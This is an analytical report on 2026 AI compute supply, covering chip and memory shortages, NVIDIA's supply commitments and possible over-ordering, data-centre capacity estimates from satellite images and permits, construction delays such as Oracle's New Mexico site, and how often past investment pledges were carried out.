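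TSMC spent $40.9 billion on capex in 2025 and plans to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026. It allotted 10% to 20% of the 2026 budget, or $5 billion to $11 billion, to packaging, testing and related work. Wei said the new spending would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027, because a factory takes two to three years to build. Most of the output TSMC adds in response to the 2025 pledges will therefore come in 2028 or later.

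Memory became at least as scarce as wafers. By October 2025, SK Hynix had found buyers for all its 2026 memory output. By December, Micron had agreed on prices and volumes for all its 2026 high-bandwidth memory, and said it could supply only half to two-thirds of what several key customers wanted. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less memory for phones, PCs and ordinary servers and raises memory prices for everyone.

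NVIDIA's purchases support the same conclusion. In July it had committed $279 billion to its suppliers, mostly through long-term memory contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to 정 (2026), *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* puts the memory share at $160 billion, or 57% of the total. By October the total had reached $390 billion, according to Schilling, in *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*. Some of the increase may reflect higher memory prices rather than more chips.

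| Date | Supply commitments | Cost of revenue in that quarter | Quarters covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50 billion | $15 billion | 3.3 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $24 billion | 11.6 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $29 billion | 13.4 |

Power and financing also limited NVIDIA's customers. In November 2025, NVIDIA (2025) named both as constraints, alongside memory and chip manufacturing. But if electricity had been a tighter limit than chip supply for most of 2026, buyers would have had less reason to wait 12 to 15 months for GPUs. NVIDIA also said it raised its sales forecast in November partly because of better support from suppliers, so supply was still limiting its forecast.

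The evidence therefore suggests that memory and advanced wafers are the main limits on chip output in 2026. Bernstein's estimate of the price of high-bandwidth memory fell by about a third between June and October, which is one hint that the memory constraint may be easing, although the analysts may have corrected an earlier guess.

### Why orders can exceed demand

In a shortage, a buyer that expects to receive half of what it orders has a reason to order twice what it needs. It can also place the same order with two suppliers and cancel whichever is slower. Each supplier then sees demand that will disappear once chips become easier to get.

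Longer delivery times can also increase orders, even when no customer exaggerates its needs. Suppose a cloud company installs 100 racks a quarter and suppliers take two quarters to deliver, so it always has 200 racks on order. If the wait grows to five quarters, it needs 500 on order, so it must order 300 extra racks just to keep installing at the same rate. If the wait then shrinks back to two quarters, the company can stop ordering for three quarters while its existing orders arrive.

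Some normal purchasing advice has the same effect. After NVIDIA's August results, SiliconANGLE recommended that businesses sign multiyear contracts for named quantities and arrange fallbacks, such as Blackwell in place of Vera Rubin. This protects each buyer, but if both suppliers treat the order as firm, one will make chips that nobody collects.

AI labs may be doing this on a much larger scale. OpenAI's plans with Broadcom, AMD and NVIDIA, including the Ohio campus, total about 25 gigawatts, while its $600 billion computing budget would be enough to rent roughly 18 gigawatts by the end of 2030. If each supplier plans for its full share, they could together prepare for about 7 gigawatts that OpenAI cannot pay for by then. OpenAI may make some of these purchases after 2030, but it has good reason to keep all three suppliers interested.

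### The shortage of 2021 and 2022

The last general chip shortage began when demand for computers and cars recovered faster than production after the first pandemic lockdowns. A US Commerce Department survey published in January 2022 found that the median buyer's stock of key chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. By spring 2022 the average wait for a chip was about 27 weeks, roughly double the usual time, according to the financial firm Susquehanna. World chip sales rose 26% in 2021 to $556 billion.

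Demand for consumer chips then fell quickly. NVIDIA's gaming sales dropped 44% in a single quarter, from $3.6 billion to $2.0 billion in the three months to July 2022. The company took charges of about $1.3 billion, mainly for unsold stock and parts it had promised to buy. Micron's annual sales halved, from $30.8 billion to $15.5 billion in the year to August 2023. World chip sales fell 8% in 2023.

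Over-ordering was only part of the cause. People who had bought computers during the lockdowns did not need new ones, and cryptocurrency miners stopped buying graphics cards. Suppliers could not tell these changes from double ordering until customers began to cut their orders. A shortage can also reverse quickly. NVIDIA went from selling everything it could make to writing off parts within about half a year.

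### Signs of over-ordering in 2026

The best evidence against large-scale double ordering is that NVIDIA's earlier order book turned into sales. National CIO Review reported that in November 2025 Kress expected $500 billion of revenue from the Blackwell and Rubin chips by the end of 2026, of which NVIDIA had already delivered $150 billion. NVIDIA's data-centre sales over the next four quarters were about $334 billion, bringing the total to roughly $484 billion with two months of 2026 left. That total includes some older products, but NVIDIA should still pass $500 billion comfortably.

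NVIDIA's order book has been a much better guide to spending than the sums investors have announced. But this has been tested only during a shortage, when a customer that cancels loses its place in the queue. In 2022, customers cancelled orders once waiting times started to fall.

Customers also seem to be using the chips they receive. Hyperscalers put Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). Companies that were stockpiling would have less reason to hurry, and rising rental prices for older GPUs suggest that few are idle. No public source gives the number of chips still in customers' warehouses.

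Inventory and prepayments give more cause for concern. According to Alpha Spread, NVIDIA's inventory rose 32% and its supply commitments rose 63% in the quarter to October 2025, while its sales rose 22%. In May 2026, Financial News' *Nvidia's Supply Chain Investment Just Crossed $145 Billion* put inventory, purchase commitments and prepayments together at almost $145 billion. By late July, the purchase commitments alone were nearly twice that.

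At the October 2026 rate of production, the $390 billion in commitments would cover more than three years of NVIDIA's costs. If sales grow 75% and gross margin is 72% to 73%, as NVIDIA expects, the same sum would cover a little under two years. Kerravala reported that Kress said the supply agreements run to the end of the decade, so suppliers will deliver the parts gradually. The commitments are therefore reasonable if NVIDIA's forecast is right, but very large if sales stay level.

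NVIDIA's charges in the July 2022 quarter equalled about 20% of its sales. The same share today would be $23 billion, which NVIDIA would reach by writing off 6% of its supply commitments. Colliander (2026) reported in *Nvidias dolda miljardrisk* that the company's auditor had singled out this area as the hardest judgement in its audit. The auditor has to estimate how many parts NVIDIA will be unable to sell, which depends on demand forecasts.

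Cancellation terms are mostly private. NVIDIA has warned investors for years that customers can cancel or delay orders with little notice and without penalty, although its newer multiyear agreements may be stricter. NVIDIA cannot cancel many of its own orders for parts. If AI labs cut their plans, NVIDIA could take losses before TSMC or the memory makers did.

NVIDIA's customers were taking longer to pay in July, which is unusual in a shortage, when sellers can normally demand early payment. NVIDIA describes the customers with longer terms as creditworthy, but some buyers may want more chips than they can currently afford.

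Suppliers' statements do little to settle the question. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Kress said the growth of leading AI labs was "limited by compute" rather than by customer demand. The labs probably believe this, but suppliers would hear the same thing from customers who were ordering too much.

### How much growth came from state and private money

NVIDIA's data-centre sales rose by $56.4 billion between the October quarters of 2025 and 2026. Customers other than hyperscalers accounted for $31.4 billion of the increase, or 56%. State money and private funding could have paid directly for at most roughly that share of the growth, because the group also includes companies that pay from their profits.

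Narrower estimates are possible if sovereign AI and the AI labs that NVIDIA supports financially account for the same shares of its growth as of its total business. Sovereign AI, at 14% of sales, would then account for about $8 billion of the increase. The labs, which NVIDIA expects to provide one-quarter of its business, would account for another $14 billion. Together they would account for $22 billion, or about 39% of the growth.

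The 39% is probably more useful than the ceiling, but it could be too high or too low. State-backed companies sometimes rent chips to labs, so the two shares may overlap, and much of what NVIDIA calls sovereign AI is private money. But the labs have grown so fast that they may account for more than a quarter of the increase. The 39% also leaves out neoclouds that depend on private loans, unless they serve those labs or count as sovereign customers.

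### The owner behind an order

NVIDIA's split of sales between hyperscalers and other customers shows who buys the chips, but often not who uses them or ultimately pays for them. Chips that OpenAI rents from Microsoft count as a hyperscaler's purchase, even if OpenAI pays with money from SoftBank or MGX. If Microsoft rents chips from a neocloud, they count as another customer's purchase, although Microsoft pays for them out of its profits.

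The second case could be large. If neoclouds spent half of the $100 billion that hyperscalers promised them in the six months to March 2026 on NVIDIA equipment over a year, they would buy $12.5 billion a quarter. That is about a quarter of the $47.5 billion NVIDIA sold to customers other than hyperscalers in the October quarter, so outside investors may account for less of the growth than the split suggests.

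Blackwood notes that NVIDIA also gave no shipment count or average price for Vera Rubin and does not separate sales for training models from sales for running them. Analysts therefore have to estimate the number of chips from revenue, and they can mistake a price rise for a rise in volume.

NVIDIA's quarterly filings normally give the share of sales that went to its largest direct customers, without naming them. In the quarter to July 2025, two customers accounted for 39% of sales. Direct customers are often server makers, so even their names might not reveal which cloud company ordered the machines. Oreskovic reported that NVIDIA postponed its filing for the October 2026 quarter to "the coming weeks" instead of publishing it with its results.

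A buyer's identity can reveal little about where chips go or who uses them. For example, either G42 or Oracle may acquire the chips for the Abu Dhabi campus. NVIDIA may record a sale to an American cloud company if Oracle buys them, or to a customer outside the hyperscalers if G42 does. In either case, the same chips could go into the same building for OpenAI to use.

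## What satellite images, permits and power data show

Data centres are harder to keep private than purchase orders because large sites can cover more than a thousand acres and developers need permits, which local governments often publish. Analysts can therefore check whether builders have started on the sites that investors have announced, and whether there is room for the chips that suppliers have sold. They can see walls, cooling equipment and power lines, but they have to infer what is inside.

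### From a photograph to a number of chips

Analysts look for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation, a combination that warehouses and factories rarely have. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are frequent enough to show when land was cleared and roofs went up. Commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less are sharp enough for analysts to count the fans on each cooling unit.

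Computers turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the cooling system limits how much they can use. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, that estimates a unit's cooling capacity from its type, its size and its fans. Two formulas then give the site's power:

> IT power = number of cooling units × capacity per unit ÷ cooling overhead
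>
> Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. Epoch AI assumes it is 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators unless it has better information.

One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans. The model puts their estimated cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what the water flow in a permit implies. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and facility power, so at a PUE of 1.2 the building has between 175 and 210 megawatts of IT power.

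Most estimates are rougher. Epoch AI expects four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, so a site estimated at 100 megawatts probably draws roughly 70 to 140. Where it could check its model against other evidence, the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of the reference value. But it had tuned the model on the same data, so errors at other sites may be larger.

Misidentifying equipment causes larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

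Other evidence helps to catch such mistakes, though each kind has its own weakness.

| Evidence | What analysts learn from it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Roofs and walls | When construction began and how fast it is going | The machines may not work for weeks or months after the building looks finished |
| Permits for diesel generators | The number and size of the generators, a guide to peak power | Some of the largest sites back up only part of their load |
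| Permits for gas plants | Planned power, often the number of buildings and the owner | Plans change, and regulators can refuse or delay them |
| Company statements | Megawatts, chip numbers and opening dates | Companies may not distinguish IT from facility power, or targets from results |

Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power per building at Stargate's Abilene site, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and chose 147. Across eight buildings, that range would put the site's total between 1.1 and 1.5 gigawatts.

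Estimating chips from power takes more guesswork, because analysts seldom know which chips a building holds. Epoch AI usually chooses the chip models by assuming that owners install chips one quarter after buying them. That choice can affect the chip estimate more than errors in the power estimate do. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists the site at 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, and projects 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028. Computing capacity would grow to about 4.5 times its starting level while power rose by two-thirds.

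Epoch AI estimates every site's cost by multiplying its IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, whatever chips the site uses. Of that, $26 billion is for servers and networking. Its $31.2 billion for Abilene is 824 megawatts at that rate, so the figure can't show whether OpenAI's partners spent more or less than they announced.

### Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI's database covered 99 sites in early December 2026, with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 20.4 gigawatts of facility power. The largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 megawatts of IT power. Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had 1,037 megawatts, and the Abilene site had 824. Such sites typically draw 60% to 80% of these capacities on average.

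An earlier version listed 96 sites and 15.1 gigawatts, including 946 megawatts at Colossus 2. Colossus 2 accounts for half of the 0.6-gigawatt increase since then.

Epoch AI projects capacity site by site, and includes a planned site only if construction has started and completion looks likely. Its projections for Stargate's five large unfinished sites total 8.1 gigawatts of facility power by the end of 2028, equal to 40% of the operating capacity at all 99 sites.

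Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Scaling up the database's 15.7 gigawatts gives a world total of about 34 gigawatts of IT power, with a range of 20 to 52. The true total may be higher, because the 46% refers to computing capacity, not power, and the missing sites may hold older chips that use more power for the same work.

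The database's coverage was only 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, so much of its growth since then comes from finding more sites. The size of the largest site is a better guide to the pace of construction, since a site that large is hard to miss. The largest site's IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

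### The dispute over delays in 2026

Developers planned to open 140 data centres with 16 gigawatts of capacity in 2026. On 24 February, Sightline Climate, which sells data on energy projects, estimated that 30% to 50% of the projects would be late (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). Builders were at work on 5 gigawatts, but up to 11 gigawatts had no sign of construction (Axios, 2026, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*). Sightline put typical build times at 12 to 18 months, so sites that had not started by February would need unusually fast construction to open by December.

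Sightline's report was less gloomy than many of the headlines. Sightline counted nearly 6 gigawatts of new capacity in 2025, a record, and expected more in 2026, although more than a quarter of 2025's 110 projects ran late. Its database contained only nine cancelled projects.

In April Bloomberg used Sightline's data to report that builders had started on about 5 of the 12 gigawatts due to open in the United States in 2026. Other outlets reported this as half of American data centres facing delay or cancellation. TechSpot (2026), for instance, applied Sightline's estimate of 30% to 50% to the United States, although Axios had described the projects as worldwide. If both descriptions were right, builders would have started on almost none of the 4 gigawatts due elsewhere, which is unlikely.

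SemiAnalysis, which sells a data-centre forecast to investors and technology companies, replied in June. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue that Sightline's sample leans towards large, speculative announcements by inexperienced developers. They say that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction on their own sites. Over six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 by about 1% for hyperscalers' own sites and by less than 5% for rented sites.

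A forecast can be stable without being accurate. Knuhtsen and colleagues also cite their prediction that the neocloud CoreWeave would have 1.7 gigawatts of active power by the end of 2026, but in June they could compare it only with CoreWeave's own guidance. Their record of spotting delays early is better evidence of accuracy. After images from October 2025 showed several buildings without cooling equipment, they warned clients that Core Scientific, a developer in Texas, would miss a 250-megawatt target for CoreWeave.

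Three other firms have published counts, each of something different.

| Who counted, and when | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline, February 2026 | Capacity due to open in 2026 | 5 GW under construction, up to 11 GW with no sign of it |
| SemiAnalysis, June 2026 | Two hyperscalers' own sites | More than 5 GW under construction |
| BloombergNEF, September 2025 | All data centres under construction, whatever their opening date | 23.1 GW worldwide, 15.9 GW of it in the US |
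| GlobalData, June 2026 | 583 projects announced in 2025 | 90% had not reached construction |
| SynMax, spring 2026 | Construction sites in satellite images | Possible delays at about 40% |

GlobalData rated only 31 of the 526 projects still waiting to start as highly likely to go ahead and 387 as moderately likely, according to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026). A project announced in 2025 that has not started by mid-2026 may still be on time, since these sites take two or three years to permit, power and build. The 149 projects from 2023 that had not started are a stronger sign that developers announce more than they can deliver.

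SynMax also sells its data, and the companies involved denied the delays it reported, but at least one of its warnings has held up. Images from early April showed one building under construction at Stargate's Shackelford site in Texas, and SynMax thought 2027 was more realistic for it than late 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40 percent of AI data center construction sites* (2026). The developer has since moved the end of construction to February 2027.

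Most of these claims are compatible. Much of the capacity that developers announce for a given year does not open that year, and a forecaster who had already left out the weakest projects would have little to revise. Additions can still set a record, as Sightline itself expected.

The main disagreement is over how much capacity was under construction for 2026, and NVIDIA's sales suggest that Sightline's figure of 5 gigawatts was too low. NVIDIA sold about $271 billion of data-centre products in the nine months to late October. By its own estimates of sales per gigawatt, that would equip roughly 9 to 10.5 gigawatts, about twice the capacity Sightline counted as under construction for the whole year. Some of those chips went into buildings finished earlier, and some may still be in storage. But customers have been putting new systems to work quickly, so it is unlikely that half of the chips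 had no data centre to run in. BloombergNEF's count is larger but doesn't resolve this, because it includes sites due to open after 2026 and data centres that are not for AI.

The effect of cancellations on chip demand depends on which projects fail. A developer without land, power or permits has rarely ordered equipment, so its cancellation usually removes no chip orders. Knuhtsen and colleagues treat a project as past this risky stage once it has at least two of the three, and preferably all three.

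### Requests for grid power in Texas

Grid connection queues exaggerate demand even more than announcements do. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing requests from large users for more than 410 gigawatts, while the state's record peak demand is about 85 gigawatts. Data centres accounted for over 87% of the requested capacity, or roughly 357 gigawatts.

Developers have reasons to request more power than they need. Grid connections are slow, so a place in the queue is valuable even to someone with no customer, and a landowner can charge more for a site with power. A company that needs one data centre can also have several developers applying on its behalf in different places. This resembles double ordering of chips during a shortage, except that a developer doesn't have to promise to buy anything.

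SemiAnalysis regards 311 gigawatts of the Texas requests as phantom demand. That leaves about 46 gigawatts of data centres, more than half the state's record peak load and twice the capacity BloombergNEF found under construction worldwide.

A Texas law, Senate Bill 6, now requires applicants to prove that they control the site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept power cuts when the grid is short of supply. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that speculative requests have slowed since. A gigawatt site costs $35 billion or more, so the site and power-cut requirements probably deter more applicants than the fee does.

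The American queue of large users seeking grid connections grew from over half a terawatt in December 2025 to more than a terawatt by June 2026. At Stargate's $50 billion per gigawatt, a terawatt of data centres would cost $50 trillion, well above the annual output of the American economy. Publicly traded companies have announced just over 50 gigawatts of new American capacity by 2030, according to SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026).

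### Nebius in New Jersey

A site can fall a few months behind schedule even when it has land, money and a customer. DataOne, a developer with no record of building data centres in the United States, is building a 300-megawatt campus in New Jersey for the neocloud Nebius. In March 2025 it aimed to finish the first 50-megawatt building in about four months using factory-made sections. Knuhtsen and colleagues used company statements and satellite images to reconstruct what followed.

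| Target set in March 2025 | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 25 MW by July 2025 | Delivered around October 2025 | 3 months |
| 50 MW by September 2025 | Probably complete in January or February 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| 100 MW by the end of 2025 | About 25 MW working in mid-December | Target missed |

Late deliveries from suppliers caused the first two months of delay. The outer shell went up fast, but installing the power and cooling equipment inside and on the roof took far longer. In September an executive said the full building would be delivered soon, but images from that month showed only enough chillers for 25 megawatts going onto the roof. In mid-December builders were still installing the second batch.

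A schedule of 10 or 11 months is still very fast for the industry, so DataOne was late mainly because its target was unrealistic. The shortfall still reduced the number of chips the site could run. If the targets refer to IT power, the 75 megawatts missing at the end of 2025 would have powered about 36,000 Blackwell chips at Abilene's ratio of chips to power.

### Doña Ana County, New Mexico

Project Jupiter, Oracle's site for OpenAI in Doña Ana County, has a much longer delay, which a satellite image would not show. Some of the buildings are up but have no electricity. The site is designed to generate its own power from natural gas, which requires an air permit and a new pipeline.

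The developers first planned gas turbines in two separate plants. Each would have emitted just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026 they postponed their decision after about 7,155 public comments. In April Oracle (2026) replaced the turbines with up to 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. The fuel cells would emit about 37 tons but need a new permit and the same pipeline.

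The gas pipeline for Oracle's 2.45 GW data center is less than 18 miles long and would cost about $60 million. It was due to open on 15 August 2026 under Oracle's contract. New Mexico twice refused to let it cross state land, and federal regulators opened a full review in May. An August filing moved the opening to February 2027, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026). Oracle is considering bringing in gas by truck, at about four times the cost.

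The air permit is also late. The state's Supreme Court paused it in August after environmental groups objected. The order also covered a water permit, according to Brown's *New Mexico pressed pause on a massive data center* (2026). The court let the process resume in September. In October, according to Heatmap News' *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case* (2026), emails showed that independent modelling pointed to more pollution than the developers had predicted, and a decision due in November looked likely to be delayed. Oracle then promised to cut emissions by more than 30%.

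Later that month, work on the power plant had not begun (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*). In early November, the developers and the state asked to postpone the public hearing on the air quality permit (Gentin, 2026, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter air quality permit*).

Estimates of when the site will open vary by about three years.

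| Whose date | What it refers to | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' original schedule | Start of operations | Late 2026 |
| Oracle, June 2026 | First delivery to the customer | First half of 2027 |
| Oracle's plan, as reported in September 2026 | Site online | 2028 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Completion | Late 2028 |
| SemiAnalysis, June 2026 | First power | 2029 |
| Fuel-cell permit application | Completion of the power plant | November 2029 |

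In September Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, which a company uses to suspend obligations because of events beyond its control. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Oracle can't end the lease (BNN Bloomberg, *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays*, 2026). If the site opens late, the notice lets Oracle pay a lower rent for longer. The investment firm Blue Owl has about $3 billion of equity in the project and earns 9% a year on it during development and about 11% after completion, a difference of about $60 million a year.

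Oracle insists that the project is on schedule. *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the analyst Jackson Ader said investors feared a longer wait for revenue from the company's backlog, and that he called Oracle's cash position the weakest of the major hyperscalers. Oracle spent $28.5 billion on capex in its latest quarter, and its free cash flow was negative $5 billion.

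The servers and networking for the site would cost far more than the rent, about $41 billion for 2.2 gigawatts of facility power at Epoch AI's average costs. A $60 million pipeline is therefore holding up equipment spending nearly 700 times as large. The developers' figure for the whole campus, up to $165 billion, is two and a half times what Epoch AI's averages imply, so it may include later generations of hardware.

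### Local opposition and elections

Doña Ana is unusual because opponents slowed a project that already had funding and a tenant, whereas they more often stop projects that are still only proposals. By April 2026, lawmakers in at least 12 states had proposed temporary bans on new data centres. Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban, when the state had less than 5 megawatts planned. Four Indiana counties that passed bans had no data centres.

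Knuhtsen and colleagues found that when a project meets opposition, hyperscalers often withdraw before a vote and build elsewhere. Most of them keep land in several places for this purpose. These moves have little effect on chip sales if the new site is ready soon.

The moratoriums have become harder to dismiss since June. Nexithon Technologies reported that New York has adopted a one-year ban and that New Mexico's legislators were considering one. Texas matters most because it has 15 of the sites in Epoch AI's database, more than any other state, and almost half of Stargate's planned American capacity.

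Many of the largest Texas sites plan to run on their own gas plants because the grid can't supply them soon enough. Each plant needs a state air permit. Texas approved Shackelford's in November, according to Cleanview. The approval followed the state's two-month pause and came about nine months before the site's first chips are due to start working. A longer pause could have left its buildings without enough power, as in New Mexico.

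Gina Hinojosa, who won November's election for governor after promising a halt to data-centre permits, takes office in January 2027. The governor appoints the three environmental commissioners, but their six-year terms end at different times, so she can't quickly replace them all. Developers with permits are safer from a halt than those still applying, and her promise gives those who haven't applied a reason to do so before January.

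### What a late building does to a chip order

A buyer whose building is late can postpone the order, send the chips to another site or store them. Postponing is the cheapest option if the supplier allows it. It may not reduce the supplier's sales during a shortage, because other customers are waiting for the chips. NVIDIA could easily resell a delivery slot with a queue as long as the one in mid-2026, but the same delay would leave it with unsold stock if the queue were short.

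A long delay also changes which chips the buyer wants. If Doña Ana gets power in 2029, Oracle will probably fill it with a successor to Rubin. Parts NVIDIA has already ordered for Rubin would have to go to other customers.

Companies with many sites can send chips elsewhere, but an older building may lack the power and cooling for a Rubin rack, which draws about 220 kilowatts. A neocloud with one large campus may have nowhere else to put its chips. A Gulf buyer could also need new US approval before passing its licensed chips to another.

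Changes to chip systems can also delay buildings. Core Scientific said its Texas buildings were late partly because of design changes to NVIDIA's GB200 systems, part of the Blackwell generation. It also cited permits, weather and construction problems.

Storing the equipment is the most expensive choice. If servers and networking cost $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power and lose their value evenly over six years, each year in a warehouse wastes $4.3 billion per gigawatt. At Doña Ana, with about 1.6 gigawatts of IT power, the loss would be almost $7 billion a year. The rent Oracle saves through the force majeure notice would cover less than 1% of that, so Oracle has a strong reason not to take delivery of the equipment until the power is certain.

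A buyer may accept chips before it can use them if it fears losing its place in the queue or expects prices to rise. NVIDIA would record the sale as usual, and its accounts would not show that the chips were idle.

Satellite images would not show chips sitting unused in warehouses. Epoch AI's chip estimates usually assume that chips go into use a quarter after their sale, so they can't be used to test that assumption. Comparing worldwide chip sales with observed capacity would in principle reveal a large stockpile, but the share of computing that Epoch AI has found could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. With a range that wide, the public data can't be used to detect a stockpile of a tenth of all AI chips.

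## How often earlier investment pledges were carried out

Pledges made before the AI boom have had time to succeed or fail, so they offer a rough guide to how much of the money pledged today will be spent. Economists have studied this mostly through foreign direct investment, in which a company builds or buys a business in another country. They usually find that companies carry out 50% to 80% of what they announce, though individual pledges vary far more.

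### Studies of foreign investment

The data most often used to track investment pledges are lists of announced greenfield projects, meaning new sites rather than purchases of existing companies. UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2025*, the annual survey by the United Nations trade body, treats these announcements as estimates of future spending, not as money already spent.

McKinsey Global Institute's *The FDI shake-up* cites earlier studies that found realisation rates of 60% to 80%. Its own data cover about 200,000 projects announced between 2015 and May 2025, but it reports progress only for the 20 largest in each industry since 2022. Companies had finished or started building 16 of the 20 oil and gas projects, 13 of the battery factories, 12 of the factories for the most advanced chips, 10 of the data centres, six of the renewable power projects and none of the hydrogen projects. Hydrogen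 developers mostly lacked buyers at the price they needed, while oil and gas companies sell into an existing market.

The 50% for data centres is a share of projects, and a site with only its foundations counts as a success. However, companies had announced most of the unstarted projects in the first half of 2025, just before McKinsey counted them. The rate was lower in the Middle East, where builders had broken ground on fewer than five of the 20 largest projects.

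China's records allow a stricter comparison because they list both the foreign investment promised in signed contracts and the amount that arrived. In *Words vs. actions*, Hornstein (2017) found that firms fulfilled an average of 59% of their pledges within two years. Pledges in press releases are less binding than Chinese investment contracts, so the share fulfilled within two years is probably lower. In *Where a contract is signed determines its value*, an earlier study of Chinese provinces, Hornstein (2011) suggested that local officials may report high contract totals because they expect to be rewarded for them. Governments that host AI projects have a similar reason to publish the largest figure available.

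Chinese companies have a lower completion rate for their own factories abroad, measured over a longer period. Since 2014 they have completed $85 billion of the $173 billion in overseas electric vehicle, wind turbine and solar panel plants they announced, or 49%, according to a Rhodium Group count in E&E News' *China isn’t building as many foreign clean tech plants as it promised*. That share will probably rise, since the newest projects have had little time to be completed.

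The same timing problem is worse for AI because announcements have grown so quickly. Greenfield announcements in strategic sectors, which include AI infrastructure and chips, rose about 40% a year, from $109 billion in 2020 to $576 billion in 2025, according to the United Nations' *Publication of the World Investment Report 2026* (2026). At that growth rate, if every project took three years and 70% eventually succeeded, only about a quarter of the money announced so far would be in finished projects today. A low completion figure for AI sites in 2026 is therefore compatible with a normal realisation rate.

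The completion rate also depends on whether it is measured by number of projects or by value. Projects worth more than $1 billion make up 1% of the announcements in McKinsey's data but about half of their value. If companies completed every smaller project and none of these, 99% of projects would succeed but about half of the money would go unspent. Nearly all the large AI commitments are in that top 1%.

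### Four pledges from 2016 and 2017

| Pledge | Promised | What followed | Share carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank to the US, December 2016 | $50 billion and 50,000 jobs | Tens of billions for US companies, jobs hard to trace | Probably most of the money |
| Saudi arms purchases from the US, May 2017 | $110 billion | $14.5 billion in signed contracts by October 2018 | 13% |
| Saudi and Abu Dhabi money for SoftBank's first Vision Fund, May 2017 | $60 billion | The fund had used about 85% of its capital by September 2019 | About 85% |
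| Foxconn's factory in Wisconsin, July 2017 | $10 billion and up to 13,000 jobs | A 2021 contract for $672 million and 1,454 jobs | 7% |

Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, announced at the White House that it would build a factory in Wisconsin to make large display panels, but it never built the plant it had described. In 2021 the state cut the tax credits on offer from $2.85 billion to $80 million to match a smaller plan. The state lost little on the credits because they depended on actual hiring and spending. Local governments did worse because they had already bought land and built roads and water pipes. In 2025 Foxconn promised another $569 million in the area, which would take its total investment there to about an eighth of its original pledge. Microsoft bought much of the empty land, and its Fairwater AI data centre now stands there, with billions of dollars of computing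 equipment.

SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, made his $50 billion promise after meeting Donald Trump, then president-elect. The money was to come from the Vision Fund, a technology fund that SoftBank had announced two months earlier, so the pledge added little to existing plans. Much of the investment that followed paid for no new equipment or jobs. For instance, a SoftBank-led group of investors in the ride-hailing company Uber bought most of its shares from existing shareholders. Son made a new promise of $100 billion in December 2024, and Stargate followed a month later.

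The Saudi arms package consisted largely of letters of intent, and some of the sales had been under discussion since the Obama administration. The 13% figure counts only signed contracts, so payments were lower still. PIF, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, also promised up to $20 billion to an infrastructure fund run by the American firm Blackstone, on condition that other investors matched it dollar for dollar. By mid-2019 the fund had raised about $14 billion, so PIF's half was about $7 billion. PIF met its commitment, but the headline figure had assumed that other investors would contribute more.

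The first Vision Fund is the clearest example of pledges being carried out. PIF promised $45 billion and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala $15 billion, together about 60% of the fund. PIF's part began as a non-binding memorandum in October 2016, became committed capital seven months later, and was mostly spent within three years of the memorandum. It probably helped that SoftBank had a contractual right to call for the money and that much of the Gulf funds' stake paid a fixed 7% a year.

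SoftBank tried to repeat this in July 2019, when it announced a second Vision Fund of about $108 billion on the strength of memorandums with outside investors. SoftBank itself would supply $38 billion. That September, the office-rental company WeWork, one of SoftBank's largest investments, abandoned its stock-market listing. The outside money never arrived, and SoftBank went ahead with its own. The manager and the type of document were the same as in 2016, so a memorandum led to investment only if investors still liked the deal when it was time to sign.

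### Investment promises in the 2025 trade deals

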